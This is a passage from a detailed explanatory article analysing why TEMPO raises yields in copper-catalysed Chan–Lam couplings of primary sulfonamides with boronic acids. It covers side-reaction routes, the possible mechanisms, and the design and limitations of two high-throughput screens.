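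Acid therefore helps oxygen renew the copper, but it also ties up the nitrogen and prevents it from binding. The TEMPO recipe contains 2 equivalents of potassium carbonate, which should neutralise most of the acid, and a sulfonamide whose nitrogen binds copper weakly. Air may renew copper slowly under those conditions, though nobody has measured this with a primary sulfonamide. The N-aryl sulfonamide work complicates this explanation because, according to West and colleagues, the chemists chose a base to produce more of the negatively charged sulfonamide, which they expected to speed up copper's reoxidation.

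### Is reoxidation really fast?

The 2009 result appears to count against using a better oxidant. If oxygen already renews copper faster than the aryl ring moves from boron to copper, renewing copper even faster with TEMPO would not speed up the coupling.

However, King, Brunold and Stahl worked in methanol under pure oxygen, and other Chan–Lam reactions respond differently to the oxygen supply. According to OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning, the sulfenamide coupling gave substantially less product in air than under pure oxygen. Gandhi and colleagues also switched from air to oxygen for their larger reactions. Pure oxygen helps in some of the other couplings that West and colleagues review, presumably because more oxygen dissolves.

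The slow step may also differ between pairs of reactants. One computational study in OpenAI's record calculated barriers of 26.4 kilocalories per mole for moving the ring and 25.4 for the copper(III) stage. The difference is smaller than the usual error of such calculations, so changing the amine or boronic acid could plausibly reverse the order. That study did not cover primary sulfonamides either.

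Reoxidation can also matter when it doesn't limit the overall rate. If boronic acid is lost because copper(I) attacks it before being reoxidized, faster reoxidation would preserve boronic acid even if the coupling ran no faster.

### Four ways to lose a boronic acid

Most of the waste in a Chan–Lam coupling takes one of four forms. Balancing the equation for each shows how many electrons it releases.

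| Route | By-product | Boronic acids used | Electrons released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protodeboronation | Ar–H | 1 | 0 |
| Oxidative deboronation | Ar–OH, a phenol | 1 | 2 |
| Diaryl ether formation | Ar–O–Ar | 2 | 4 |
| Homocoupling | Ar–Ar, a biaryl | 2 | 2 |

In protodeboronation, a hydrogen simply takes the place of the boron, so no oxidant is involved. Oxidative deboronation puts an –OH group there instead. The resulting phenol can then act as a coupling partner and take a ring from a second boronic acid, which gives the ether. In homocoupling, two rings join directly. (The names can confuse, because some chemists call ether formation "oxidative homocoupling".)

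Vantourout and colleagues coupled a boronic acid containing two linked benzene rings with piperidine and measured how much of the acid was lost to side reactions. They used two molecules of boronic acid for each molecule of amine, along with a full equivalent of copper, and the product formed in 87% yield. Of every 200 molecules of boronic acid, 87 ended up in the product, 68 had their boron replaced by hydrogen, 6 became phenol and 32 went into 16 molecules of ether. The yield based on the amine alone does not show this waste, and most chemists do not report by-products at all.

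The standard mixture contained molecular sieves, a porous solid that soaks up water. When the chemists left them out, phenol rose from 6% to 45% and the product fell from 87% to 65%. Patrick Lam had earlier used the heavy isotope oxygen-18 to trace the phenol's oxygen to water. This suggests that the phenol forms in a competing Chan–Lam coupling, with water as the partner.

Drying everything only partly prevents the side reactions. Under especially dry conditions, phenol dropped to 3% and the ether disappeared, but protodeboronation stayed at 69%, some biaryl appeared and the yield was just 50%. Gandhi and colleagues got slightly better results when they included water in their sulfonamide procedure.

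Boronic acids seem to undergo protodeboronation when no faster reaction is available. In another experiment, Vantourout and colleagues started with equal amounts of boronic acid and piperidine, and then doubled the piperidine. Protodeboronation fell from 41% to 14% and the product rose from 49% to 72%. A slow-reacting partner such as a primary sulfonamide should use up the boronic acid more slowly, so more of it should be lost to protodeboronation.

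Homocoupling is usually a smaller problem, but *Copper-Catalyzed Homocoupling of Boronic Acids* describes it at room temperature with simple copper salts and potassium carbonate, which is also the base in the TEMPO recipe.

All of this waste can be avoided. *Chan–Evans–Lam Couplings with Copper Iminoarylsulfonate Complexes* describes reactions in which copper bound to a specially designed ligand avoided the typical side reactions, with only 2.5 mol% of the catalyst and no excess of boronic acid. However, the coupling partners were mostly amines and nitrogen-containing rings, and designing a ligand takes more effort than adding a ready-made reagent.

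### Copper(I), peroxide and the missing boronic acid

To find out which form of copper does the damage, Vantourout and colleagues stirred the boronic acid with each form for an hour, without any amine. The difference showed up in the phenol:

| Copper added | Phenol | Protodeboronation |
|---|---|---|
| Copper(I) acetate | 40% | 56% |
| Copper(II) acetate | 9% | 63% |

They concluded that phenol forms mainly before copper(I) is reoxidized, so slow reoxidation leads to more waste. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Highly Efficient Synthesis of Phenols by Copper-Catalyzed Oxidative Hydroxylation of Arylboronic Acids*, deliberately used copper to make phenols this way, in excellent yields in water at room temperature.

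Rzymkowski and colleagues suggest that the step that renews the copper is another cause of boronic acid loss. When oxygen takes electrons from copper(I), its reduction may stop at peroxide or at a compound in which oxygen is still attached to copper. Peroxide efficiently converts boronic acids to phenols. One of its oxygen atoms attaches to the boron, the ring shifts from the boron to that oxygen, and water then splits off the phenol.

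If every coupling leaves one molecule of peroxide, and each molecule of peroxide destroys one molecule of boronic acid, then each molecule of product uses up two molecules of boronic acid. With the 1.29 equivalents of boronic acid in the TEMPO recipe, the yield could not exceed about 65%. Peroxide alone would therefore not explain a mean yield of 17% without TEMPO, but it could account for part of the shortfall.

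The evidence for this idea is weaker than its references suggest. Rzymkowski and colleagues cite the 2017 study and the 2019 review, but the 2017 study identifies copper(I) itself as the cause and does not mention peroxide. The review traces the phenol's oxygen to water, which counts against peroxide because a phenol made by peroxide should contain oxygen from the air.

Peroxide is not ruled out, though. The test with copper(I) acetate was run in air, so it cannot distinguish damage by copper(I) from damage by whatever forms when air oxidises the copper(I). Repeating the test under nitrogen would help. So would an oxygen-18 experiment with a primary sulfonamide at 60 °C, because Lam's labelling result may not apply under those conditions.

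### TEMPO with copper

TEMPO becomes TEMPOH when it gains an electron and a hydrogen ion. When it loses an electron, it becomes a positively charged oxoammonium ion with a double bond between nitrogen and oxygen. This ion is a much stronger oxidant than TEMPO and can take two electrons at once as it turns into TEMPOH. The count of 2 equivalents stays the same, because something must first remove an electron from TEMPO to make the ion.

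In a 2013 study that Rzymkowski and colleagues cite, Jessica Hoover, Bradford Ryland and Stahl worked out how TEMPO and copper oxidise alcohols together. The alcohol binds to copper(II) and gives up two electrons, one to copper and the other, along with a proton, to TEMPO. Oxygen then restores both, so a small amount of each is enough.

This precedent is less direct than it looks, because in the alcohol reaction oxygen renews the copper, while TEMPO helps copper(II) oxidise the alcohol. The closest parallel to TEMPO's role in the Chan–Lam cycle is that of the second copper(II) atom, which takes an electron from the copper carrying the ring. TEMPO might replace this second copper, which would be most useful when copper is scarce, but this is an inference from the alcohol chemistry. Copper can also catalyse alcohol oxidation without such a partner. *Homogeneous copper-catalyzed aerobic oxidation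 of alcohols and aldehydes* (Petkov and Simeonov, 2026) divides the field into systems with and without a nitroxyl radical (another name for an aminoxyl).

Electrochemistry provides a better precedent for renewing copper without oxygen. An electrode can remove electrons directly, but copper tends to lose them slowly, metal can build up on the other electrode, and the current may oxidise the starting materials. In 2021, Walker, Sevov and colleagues addressed these problems by adding a redox mediator, a dissolved substance that carries electrons from the copper to the electrode. The mediator sped up the oxidation of spent copper, and the Chan–Lam coupling ran without air. TEMPO could in principle also take electrons from the copper, but it would end up in its N–OH form instead of passing them to an electrode. According to OpenAI's record, however, the 2021 study does not establish a method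 for sulfonamides that works with heat alone.

An earlier electrochemical method also suggests that removing copper(I) protects the boronic acid. *Recent advances in electrochemical copper catalysis for modern organic synthesis* describes a 2019 reaction between two copper electrodes. To suppress side reactions, chemists plated the unstable copper(I) onto one electrode as metal, then reversed the current after ten minutes to return the copper to solution. The method worked with electron-poor boronic acids, which usually couple poorly.

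None of these mechanistic studies tested TEMPO with a primary sulfonamide. TEMPO had appeared in Chan–Lam chemistry before, including in Lam's work of 2001. In the nearest example in the 2019 review, chemists were adding a cyclopropyl group, a three-membered carbon ring, to a sulfonamide with only one hydrogen on its nitrogen, in batches of 60–80 kg. They tried solid oxidants to avoid handling pure oxygen on that scale. West and colleagues report that TEMPO was ineffective, and that a mixture of 5% oxygen in nitrogen solved the problem. This failure is weak evidence about primary sulfonamides and arylboronic acids, because the group being attached was not aromatic and the copper carried a ligand, but it does show that TEMPO cannot always replace oxygen.

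### Four possible roles for TEMPO

TEMPO could improve the coupling by renewing copper more cleanly, removing reactive oxygen species such as peroxide, binding to copper or trapping radicals. The table shows how each would affect the product and the phenol. These predictions are partly inferred because Rzymkowski and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

| Role | Source of the idea | Product | Phenol | Telling result |
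|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner copper reoxidation | Rzymkowski and colleagues; the 2017 study supports the link to phenol | More | Less | TEMPO still works without air |
| Removal of reactive oxygen species | Inference from the peroxide suggestion | More, because more boronic acid survives | Less | Without air, yield stays at the limit set by copper |
| Binding to copper | OpenAI's record lists it; the details are inference | More or less | May not change | An additive that binds copper but accepts no electrons works too |
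| Trapping of radicals | OpenAI's record | Less if the coupling needs radicals, more if they only cause waste | Less if radicals lead to it | Aryl rings turn up attached to TEMPO |

Cleaner reoxidation of copper has the most support. Copper(I) gave over four times as much phenol as copper(II), so anything that shortens the lifetime of copper(I) should reduce the loss of boronic acid. Unlike oxygen, TEMPO also cannot turn into peroxide. However, it needs hydrogen ions to become TEMPOH, and potassium carbonate leaves few of them, so the shortage of acid might limit TEMPO as it does oxygen. If cleaner reoxidation is the right explanation, other mild oxidants should also help. OpenAI's record includes a proposal to compare TEMPO with benzoquinone, another mild oxidant, and to take improvement from both as a sign that copper's reoxidation is limiting the reaction. If benzoquinone failed, the result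 would be harder to interpret, because benzoquinone might react with the other ingredients.

The idea that TEMPO works by removing reactive oxygen species is harder to defend chemically. Aminoxyls such as TEMPO do react with superoxide, which is oxygen with one extra electron, but they convert it into oxygen and hydrogen peroxide, and the peroxide could still destroy boronic acid. TEMPO would protect the boronic acid more effectively by taking electrons from copper(I) before oxygen does, so that less peroxide forms. The lower level of peroxide would then be a result of cleaner copper reoxidation.

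Binding to copper is a plausible explanation because the best recipe has ten molecules of TEMPO for every copper atom, so even a weak attraction could change how the copper behaves. In *Mechanism of Cu-Catalyzed Iododeboronation*, Andrews, Carpentier and colleagues (2023) studied a related reaction that replaces boron with iodine and found that the ligand phenanthroline helps the ring move to copper. The copper also has to lose and regain that ligand during the steps in which it gains and loses electrons, so a molecule that binds too tightly could slow the reaction. TEMPO's four methyl groups probably keep it from binding tightly. If binding were the whole explanation, the benefit should depend on the ratio of TEMPO to copper, whereas an electron acceptor's benefit should depend more on the ratio of TEMPO to sulfonamide.

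Many chemists would first think of TEMPO as a radical trap. They often add it to a reaction as a test, and if the reaction stops, they suspect that radicals are involved. The accepted Chan–Lam cycle has no free aryl radicals, since the ring passes directly from boron to copper. Schubert, Carpentier and colleagues (2026), in *Enantioconvergent Chan–Evans–Lam C(sp3)–O Coupling*, used a radical route for other boron compounds, benzyl and allyl boronic esters, but those form far more stable radicals than an aromatic ring does. Trapping could raise the yield of the sulfonamide coupling only if radicals were destroying boronic acid and the coupling itself did not depend on them.

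Three of the four explanations can account for both more product and less phenol, so measuring these two compounds cannot tell those explanations apart. The data on dose and related additives in the second screen narrow the choice somewhat. Running the coupling under nitrogen with 20 mol% copper and 2 equivalents of TEMPO would be a more decisive test. Copper alone could then give at most a 10% yield, so a yield clearly above that would mean that TEMPO had taken up the electrons.

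## The first screen: ten oxidants compared on 96 pairs of molecules

If renewing the copper were all that mattered, many oxidants besides TEMPO should raise the yield. Molecule.one's first screen compared TEMPO with nine other oxidants and with air alone. GPT-5.4 had initially doubted that TEMPO would help, according to Jastrzębski in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*.

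### 53 sets of conditions

The screen paired each of 12 primary sulfonamides with each of 8 boronic acids, for a total of 96 pairs. Some sulfonamides had carbon chains and others had aromatic rings, including rings containing atoms other than carbon. The boronic acids differed in how crowded and how electron-rich their rings were. Rzymkowski and colleagues chose both sets to resemble molecules drug chemists commonly handle.

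They ran all 96 pairs under 53 sets of conditions, for 5,088 reactions. That is exactly 53 × 96, so they ran each pair once under each set of conditions. Gandhi and colleagues, by contrast, collected their data in triplicate. Without repeats, a surprising result in a single well could easily be a fluke, but this matters much less for an average over 96 wells.

Six of the 53 sets had no added oxidant, six had TEMPO, and each of the other nine oxidants was used in four or five. The sets also differed in base (potassium carbonate, cesium fluoride or the organic base 2,6-lutidine), solvent and copper loading (10, 20 or 40 mol%). Testing every combination of additive (ten oxidants or none), base and copper loading would take 99 sets even with a single solvent. The screen therefore covers the combinations unevenly, which makes some comparisons harder to interpret.

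Each well held 28.6 µL of liquid with the sulfonamide at 14 millimolar, because the molecules would not reliably dissolve at higher concentrations in this format. Gandhi and colleagues' flask protocol uses a concentration about seven times as high. Byrski told Buntz that measured yields tend to be lower at microlitre scale than in larger reactions, and dilution may be one reason.

The table lists the ten oxidants. The last column gives the estimated number of electrons each dose could take up per molecule of sulfonamide, based on the oxidant's usual reactions.

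| Oxidant | What it is | Equivalents | Electrons per sulfonamide |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPO | a stable radical | 1 | 1 |
| NMO (N-methylmorpholine N-oxide) | an amine carrying an extra oxygen atom | 1 | 2 |
| p-Benzoquinone | a mild organic oxidant | 1 | 2 |
| Dess–Martin periodinane | an iodine compound used to oxidise alcohols | 1 | 2 |
| Selectfluor | a fluorinating agent | 0.5 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
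| tert-Butyl peroxide | a bulky organic peroxide | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hydrogen peroxide | the simplest peroxide | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sodium percarbonate | a solid that releases hydrogen peroxide | 0.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Oxone | a salt containing a sulfur-based peroxide | 0.5 | at least 1 |
| Ammonium persulfate | a strongly oxidising salt | 0.5 | 1 |

Rzymkowski and colleagues used one equivalent of the milder oxidants and half an equivalent of most of the harsher ones, to limit damage to the starting materials. The dose of Selectfluor is uncertain. The article gives it as 0.5 equivalents, but the tables in the supporting information list 100 mol%, or 1 equivalent, for all five sets of conditions that contained it. The tables are probably right, since they agree with one another. If so, Selectfluor was used at the full dose, and a smaller amount might have done less harm.

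The unequal doses do not explain TEMPO's success. Forming each molecule of product releases two electrons, so a 20% yield releases 0.4 electrons per molecule of sulfonamide. Every dose in the table could absorb that many, and TEMPO's dose could absorb no more than any other oxidant's.

### Turning a peak into a yield

A pipetting robot dispensed the ingredients as solutions, except for the two inorganic bases, which came coated on small beads. After 18 hours of heating, each well received a caffeine solution and EDTA, which binds copper tightly. The team then filtered the mixtures and analysed them by liquid chromatography, in which liquid carries the mixture through a packed column and different compounds come out at different times. A detector records how much light each compound absorbs, and a mass spectrometer helps identify it.

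Each compound appears as a peak, and the area of the peak grows in proportion to the amount. The caffeine serves as a yardstick because its amount is known: 0.1 µmol, a quarter of the amount of sulfonamide. In general form, the calculation is

yield = 0.25 × (product peak ÷ caffeine peak) × (caffeine's absorption per molecule ÷ product's absorption per molecule)

If the two peaks were equally large and the two molecules absorbed equally strongly, the yield would be 25%.

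The last term is difficult to obtain. Chemists normally find it by measuring a pure sample of the product, as Gandhi and colleagues did. Rzymkowski and colleagues instead calculated how strongly each product should absorb light, using density functional theory, a quantum-chemical method. They kept the details of both the absorption prediction and the yield calculation confidential, but offer to share them privately on request.

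Other groups' results with similar shortcuts give a rough idea of the likely error. McDonald, Koscher and colleagues (2024) predicted absorption with a neural network trained on about 38,000 measurements, and their yield estimates were typically within 20% of the true value (*Calibration-free reaction yield quantification by HPLC with a machine-learning model*). *Calibration-free quantification and automated data analysis for high-throughput reaction screening* (Katzenburg, Boser and colleagues, 2024) put the median error of that approach at 18%. With an error of up to 20%, a true yield of 25% could appear as anything from 20% to 30%. Molecule.one's method could be more or less accurate, since it calculates absorption differently.

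Katzenburg and colleagues avoid the problem by converting every compound to methane before detection, so that the signal depends only on the number of carbon atoms. Their mean error was 2.2%. However, the method uses gas chromatography, which requires molecules to vaporise without breaking down, and many drug-like molecules do not.

### Good for ranking, weaker for exact yields

An error in a product's predicted absorption matters little when comparing conditions, because the same pair of starting materials gives the same product under every set of conditions. If the error makes the yield look 20% too high without TEMPO, it will also make the yield look 20% too high with TEMPO, so the ratio between the two will be correct.

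The error does matter in comparisons between different products. One sulfonamide may appear to outperform another only because the calculation underestimates how strongly its product absorbs. The error can also change the hit rate, which depends on a fixed threshold. A product with a true yield of 26% would count as a hit if the estimate were 20% too high. Such errors could shift the hit rates with and without TEMPO, though usually in the same direction.

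Errors that differ between conditions are more serious. If an additive or one of its by-products left the column at the same time as the product, the two peaks would merge and the additive would appear to raise the yield. Such overlaps are a real concern because each run in the main analysis lasted only three minutes. Rzymkowski and colleagues checked for them by re-running samples from the best recipe of the second screen, and the matching controls, with a slower method that separates compounds better, and they reached the same conclusions. That check covered TEMPO but none of the other nine oxidants.

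Pipetting adds some random error. McDonald and colleagues found that it caused most of the error in their test mixtures, especially when the robot dispensed less than 2 µL. Molecule.one's robot dispensed 2 µL of sulfonamide solution. The caffeine was added after the reaction, so it cannot correct an error in that volume.

However, averaging reduces random error. Katzenburg and colleagues, who used the same model of robot, ran one reaction in all 96 wells of a plate and found a standard deviation of only 2.6 percentage points. Their reaction was easier to handle than a copper coupling with undissolved base. But even if the random error in each of Molecule.one's wells were 10 points, an average over 96 wells would be uncertain by only about 1 point.

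Outside chemists cannot check any of this against the individual results. Byrski told Buntz there was no plan to release the raw data from the screens, although the protocols, tables of conditions and bench experiments are public. Gandhi and colleagues put their full data set in the Open Reaction Database, a public archive, and their code on GitHub. OpenAI lists the reliance on high-throughput estimates as a limitation and says the work still needs independent reproduction.

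### TEMPO came first and seven oxidants did harm

At 10 mol% copper, the mean estimated yield rose from 12.2% without an added oxidant to 19.6% with 1 equivalent of TEMPO, and the hit rate rose from 9.9% to 26.6%. TEMPO came first on both measures. Rzymkowski and colleagues ranked conditions mainly by hit rate because they wanted a recipe that works for many pairs.

About 10 of the 96 pairs gave more than 30% without TEMPO, and about 26 did with it. The percentages behind these counts do not correspond to whole numbers of pairs. A few missing readings or two measurements per pair could account for this, but Rzymkowski and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, which is too small to affect the conclusion.

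The relative gain was large, but the starting yield was low, and about three-quarters of the pairs still gave yields below 30%. Air was already renewing the copper to some extent in the control, because the average yield there was above the 5% maximum that 10 mol% copper could give on its own. On average, each copper atom changed from copper(II) to copper(I) about 2.4 times in the control and 3.9 times with TEMPO.

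Only NMO and tert-butyl peroxide gave mean yields about the same as the control or slightly higher. The other seven oxidants lowered the yield substantially. The table gives the base and solvent used for each, which matter for the comparison. All the mixtures also contained some DMA.

| Additive | Base | Main solvent | Mean yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | cesium fluoride | dioxane | 12.2% |
| TEMPO | potassium carbonate | diglyme | 19.6% |
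| NMO | potassium carbonate | diglyme | close to control |
| tert-Butyl peroxide | potassium carbonate | diglyme | close to control |
| Hydrogen peroxide | potassium carbonate | diglyme | lower |
| p-Benzoquinone | potassium carbonate | diglyme | lower |
| Dess–Martin periodinane | cesium fluoride | diglyme | lower |
| Selectfluor | potassium carbonate | dioxane with water | lower |
| Oxone | potassium carbonate | dioxane with water | lower |
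| Sodium percarbonate | cesium fluoride | dioxane with water | lower |
| Ammonium persulfate | 2,6-lutidine | dioxane with water | lower |

The strong oxidants often increased oxidative deboronation, whereas TEMPO reduced it compared with the control. This fits the idea that the strong oxidants lower the yield by destroying the boronic acid.

In the worst case, even half an equivalent of hydrogen peroxide could limit the yield to 29%. Each well starts with 1.29 equivalents of boronic acid. The peroxide could convert 0.5 equivalents to phenol, and the phenol could consume another 0.5 equivalents by forming ether, leaving only 0.29 equivalents for the sulfonamide. This shows why a reduced dose did not make the harsher oxidants safe.

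Rzymkowski and colleagues conclude that TEMPO does more than act as an oxidant for the copper. The benzoquinone result at least partly supports this. Benzoquinone is also a mild oxidant and can accept twice as many electrons as TEMPO, yet it lowered the yield when the team tested it at the same dose with the same base and solvent. Adding a mild electron acceptor is therefore not enough to raise the yield. TEMPO could still work by reoxidizing the copper more cleanly, since benzoquinone may have reacted with the other ingredients.

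### A control with a different base and solvent

In the article, Rzymkowski and colleagues describe comparing TEMPO with no oxidant at equal copper loading, but the supporting information shows that the base and solvent also differed. The control contained cesium fluoride in DMA and dioxane, while the TEMPO reaction contained potassium carbonate in DMA and diglyme. Judging from these conditions alone, some of the gain from 12.2% to 19.6% could have come from the different base or solvent.

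The way the team chose the control makes this unlikely. For each additive, they reported the best result among all its sets of conditions with 10 mol% copper. Three such sets had no oxidant, and one of them matched the TEMPO reaction exactly in base, solvent and copper. The cesium fluoride control was reported as the best of the three, so the matching control presumably did no better. Comparing TEMPO with the matching control would then show at least as large a benefit. The team has not published that control's yield, which would have settled the question.

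NMO and tert-butyl peroxide provide a second check. Both were tested with potassium carbonate in diglyme, exactly as TEMPO was, and neither gave much more product than the control. If the base and solvent had caused TEMPO's gain, these two oxidants should have shown it too, unless each lowered the yield just enough to cancel it out.

Choosing the best result for each additive favors additives with more attempts, because more attempts make a high result by chance more likely. At this copper loading, TEMPO had four attempts, the control had three and Dess–Martin periodinane had two. Because each result is an average over 96 pairs, an extra attempt is unlikely to explain much of a 7.4-point difference.

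The fall in oxidative deboronation is less certain. The team picked the control for its yield of product, so there is no reason to expect it also had the least deboronation of the three. The base could easily affect deboronation. In the NMR tests by Gandhi and colleagues, cesium fluoride, unlike potassium carbonate, partly shifted the boron signal, which suggests that it binds to the boronic acid. The second screen is firmer evidence because it compared reactions with the same base and solvent at 20 mol% copper, and those with TEMPO again gave more product and less deboronation.

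Water makes the results for Selectfluor, Oxone, sodium percarbonate and ammonium persulfate hard to interpret. These four dissolve poorly in the organic solvents, so the team added water to about 7% of the volume. This came to about 2 µL in each well, or nearly 280 molecules of water for every molecule of sulfonamide, whereas Gandhi and colleagues used ten. The mechanistic studies found that water can also supply the oxygen atom for the phenol by-product. No control in the first screen contained added water without an oxidant, so it is impossible to tell how much of the harm came from the oxidants and how much from the water. These four worked badly in the mixtures tested, but the results don't allow a fair ranking against TEMPO.

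### Each oxidant at its own best

Rzymkowski and colleagues also compared each oxidant's best result from all 53 sets, at any copper loading. This allows for the possibility that an oxidant looked poor at 10 mol% only because it needed more copper. Benzoquinone, Selectfluor, sodium percarbonate and Dess–Martin periodinane all did best at 40 mol% copper, and NMO at 20 mol%.

TEMPO still came first, with the same 10 mol% recipe as before. The best control now used the same base and solvent as that recipe but four times as much copper. With that much copper, a control could reach a 20% yield even if none of the copper were regenerated. Adding TEMPO therefore worked better than simply adding more copper.

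This comparison can help a chemist choose a recipe from the screen, but it cannot isolate the effect of each oxidant because the copper, base and solvent also vary. The screen also didn't test every oxidant under the same range of conditions. For example, it never used diglyme with any of the four oxidants that needed water, or 40 mol% copper with hydrogen peroxide. A better recipe for one of the losing oxidants might exist outside the 53 sets. The screen also never combined TEMPO with potassium carbonate and diglyme at more than 10 mol% copper.

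### Was there enough oxygen in the wells?

The solid bases absorb moisture from the air, so the team filled the plates in a glovebox under argon, an unreactive gas. They then sealed the plates with aluminium foil in ordinary air. None of the conditions used pure oxygen. If argon remained in the wells, or if the reactions used up the oxygen under the foil, the controls would have run short of oxidant, making TEMPO look more useful than it would be in an open flask.

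The size of the wells allows a rough estimate of the oxygen supply. After the reaction, the team added 190 µL of caffeine solution to each well, so there must have been at least that much space above the liquid. That much air holds about 1.6 µmol of oxygen. Even if every molecule of boronic acid became product, phenol or ether, the reactions in a well would use at most about 0.52 µmol. Each well could therefore have held about three times the largest amount needed.

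Leftover argon would reduce this margin, but even a well containing one-third air and two-thirds argon would have had roughly enough oxygen. Argon is heavier than air and could linger briefly in a well, but gases diffuse across a centimetre within about a minute, so a short wait before sealing would have let most of the air in. Rzymkowski and colleagues do not say how long the plates stood open.

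In a standard well, 28.6 µL forms a layer about a millimetre deep. Dissolved oxygen can cross that layer in several minutes even without stirring, which should be fast enough over 18 hours. A total lack of oxygen is therefore unlikely to explain the low yields in the controls.

There may also have been enough oxygen in total, but at too low a concentration to reoxidize the copper quickly. Air is about one-fifth oxygen, so using pure oxygen would raise the dissolved concentration about fivefold. Gandhi and colleagues tried pure oxygen with the protocol of Vantourout and colleagues, and generally got slightly more of the wanted product but also more of the diarylated one. If primary sulfonamides respond similarly under Molecule.one's conditions, pure oxygen might provide part of the gain seen with TEMPO, but with more diarylation.

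If the wells had been short of usable oxygen, several of the other oxidants should also have helped, but NMO and tert-butyl peroxide made little difference, even though they did not lower the yield. This is suggestive at best, because both may react slowly with copper(I) at 60 °C. TEMPO still helped most of the pairs in the later bench reactions, which were run in vials open to the air through a needle. That makes an artefact of the sealed plate less likely, but those reactions also used air rather than pure oxygen. To choose between adding TEMPO and supplying pure oxygen, a chemist would need to see both recipes run under pure oxygen, and the team has not reported that experiment.

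## The second screen: dose, related additives and range of molecules

In the first screen, every TEMPO reaction used 1 equivalent of TEMPO, and the best recipe contained 10 mol% copper. Rzymkowski and colleagues based the second screen on that recipe. They varied the amounts of TEMPO and copper together, changed other ingredients one at a time, and tried three compounds related to TEMPO.

### 52 sets of conditions

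The team ran 52 sets of conditions on 96 pairs of molecules, for 4,992 reactions. The table sorts the sets by what changed.

| What changed | Sets |
|---|---|
| Amounts of TEMPO and copper(II) acetate | 22 |
| Type or amount of base | 10 |
| Solvent, including added water | 6 |
| Copper salt | 3 |
| A relative of TEMPO in its place | 3 |
| NMO alone, or TEMPO mixed with NMO or benzoquinone | 3 |
| Amount of boronic acid | 2 |
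| Potassium tert-butoxide in butanol and water | 2 |
| Temperature (80 °C) | 1 |

The 22 sets in the first row matter most. Twenty of them combine four copper loadings (2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mol%) with five amounts of TEMPO (none, 0.05, 0.25, 1 and 2 equivalents). The other two are an extra TEMPO dose of 0.5 equivalents at 10 mol% copper and a control with 40 mol% copper and no TEMPO. All 22 use the same base, solvent and temperature, which fixes the main weakness of the first screen, where the published control had a different base and solvent from the TEMPO reaction.

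Two of the 52 sets look identical in Rzymkowski and colleagues' table, each with 4 equivalents of cesium fluoride. One of the 4s is probably a misprint for 2, because the team tested potassium carbonate and potassium phosphate at both amounts.

Two of the twelve sulfonamides and one of the eight boronic acids had run out after the first screen, so the team replaced them. The two screens therefore share only 70 of their 96 pairs, and their averages are not strictly comparable. The second screen repeated the first screen's best recipe, so the other recipes can be compared with it within the same screen.

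### From 15 pairs to 36

The best recipe used 2 equivalents of TEMPO and 20 mol% copper. Its control was identical except that it contained no TEMPO.

| Average over 96 pairs | No TEMPO | 2 equivalents of TEMPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean estimated yield | 16.6% | 25.2% | up 8.6 points, or 52% |
| Hit rate (yield above 30%) | 15.6% | 37.5% | up 21.9 points, or 2.4 times |
| Pairs above 30% | 15 | 36 | 21 more |

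The mean yield rose by about half, while the number of hits more than doubled. The mean is the better measure of TEMPO's effect, because the hit rate depends on a fixed 30% threshold and makes the effect look larger. A pair that moves from 25% to 34% becomes a new hit, although its yield has risen by only 9 points. If every pair had gained exactly 8.6 points, all those that started between 21.4% and 30% would have become hits, and 21 such pairs would account for the whole increase in hits.

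Sixty of the 96 pairs still gave yields below 30%, though a low yield can be enough for a drug chemist who needs a few milligrams. With 0.225 millimoles of sulfonamide, the amount the team used in its flasks, a 20% yield of a typical product is about 15 milligrams. Byrski told Buntz that the broad range of molecules makes the method immediately usable in drug discovery. Whether he is right depends on how many of the 60 pairs gave 10–20% and how many gave almost nothing, which the team has not published.

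Chance is unlikely to explain the gain. Even with a random error of 10 points in every well, the difference between two averages over 96 wells would be uncertain by only about 1.4 points. An error across a whole plate is a greater concern. If the robot prepared each set of conditions on its own plate, a bad batch of base or caffeine solution could have shifted all 96 results together, and averaging would not remove that error. The results at other doses are evidence against this, because a fault in one plate would not make the yield rise with the amount of TEMPO across many plates.

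The team also picked this recipe because it scored highest, so chance probably raised its score a little. With errors of about a point, the true gain might be 7 or 8 points instead of 8.6.

### What 88% and 83% refer to

OpenAI reports that yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids (7 of 8) and 83% of the sulfonamides (10 of 12). These are percentages of the compounds tested, not of individual reactions.

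To get these percentages, the team averaged each boronic acid's yield over its 12 sulfonamide partners, and each sulfonamide's yield over its 8 boronic acid partners, with and without TEMPO. A boronic acid counts as improved if its average went up, even if TEMPO lowered the yield with several of its partners. The share of individual pairs that improved could therefore be higher or lower than either percentage. The supporting information charts the estimated yields of all 96 pairs, but only to compare TEMPO with 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, so it doesn't show how many pairs did better with TEMPO than without it.

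The preprint also disagrees slightly with OpenAI's figure for sulfonamides. It names one exception in each group, boronic acid B01 and sulfonamide S04, and describes both as slightly worse with TEMPO. One exception among 12 sulfonamides would be a success rate of 92%. A second sulfonamide may have shown no change, in which case OpenAI would not have counted it as improved and the preprint would not have listed it as worse.

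One of the 12 sulfonamides could appear to do slightly worse with TEMPO by chance, even if TEMPO helped them all, because each one's average comes from only eight wells. A random error of 10 points per well would make the measured change uncertain by about 5 points.

### Which molecules gain

Sulfonamides with electron-withdrawing groups gave some of the highest yields. Gandhi and colleagues found the same trend in their survey, with different solvents and no TEMPO, so it probably reflects the sulfonamides themselves. S12 was one of the best despite having a group next to the sulfonamide that might have blocked the copper. A heavily substituted pyrazole, S05, averaged about 28%, and pyrazoles had also done well in the survey.

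The boronic acids differed more sharply. The table covers the seven that Rzymkowski and colleagues discuss.

| Boronic acid | Main feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B03 | pyridine ring with an amide group | highest yields of the eight |
| B05 | similar to B03, with a CF₃ group | third highest |
| B08 | plain benzene ring | consistently good |
| B04 | benzene ring with a methyl group opposite the boron | consistently good |
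| B02 | dimethylamino group next to the boron | 21% on average with TEMPO, an improvement |
| B07 | morpholine group opposite the boron | very low |
| B01 | dimethylamino group one position further from the boron than in B02 | very low, and slightly worse with TEMPO |

TEMPO helped electron-poor boronic acids the most. This is useful because they are often difficult to couple in Chan–Lam reactions, and because many of the rings in modern drugs are electron-poor. Why they benefit more is unclear. An electron-poor ring may transfer to copper more slowly, which would leave its boronic acid exposed to oxidation for longer, so an additive that limits oxidation would help more.

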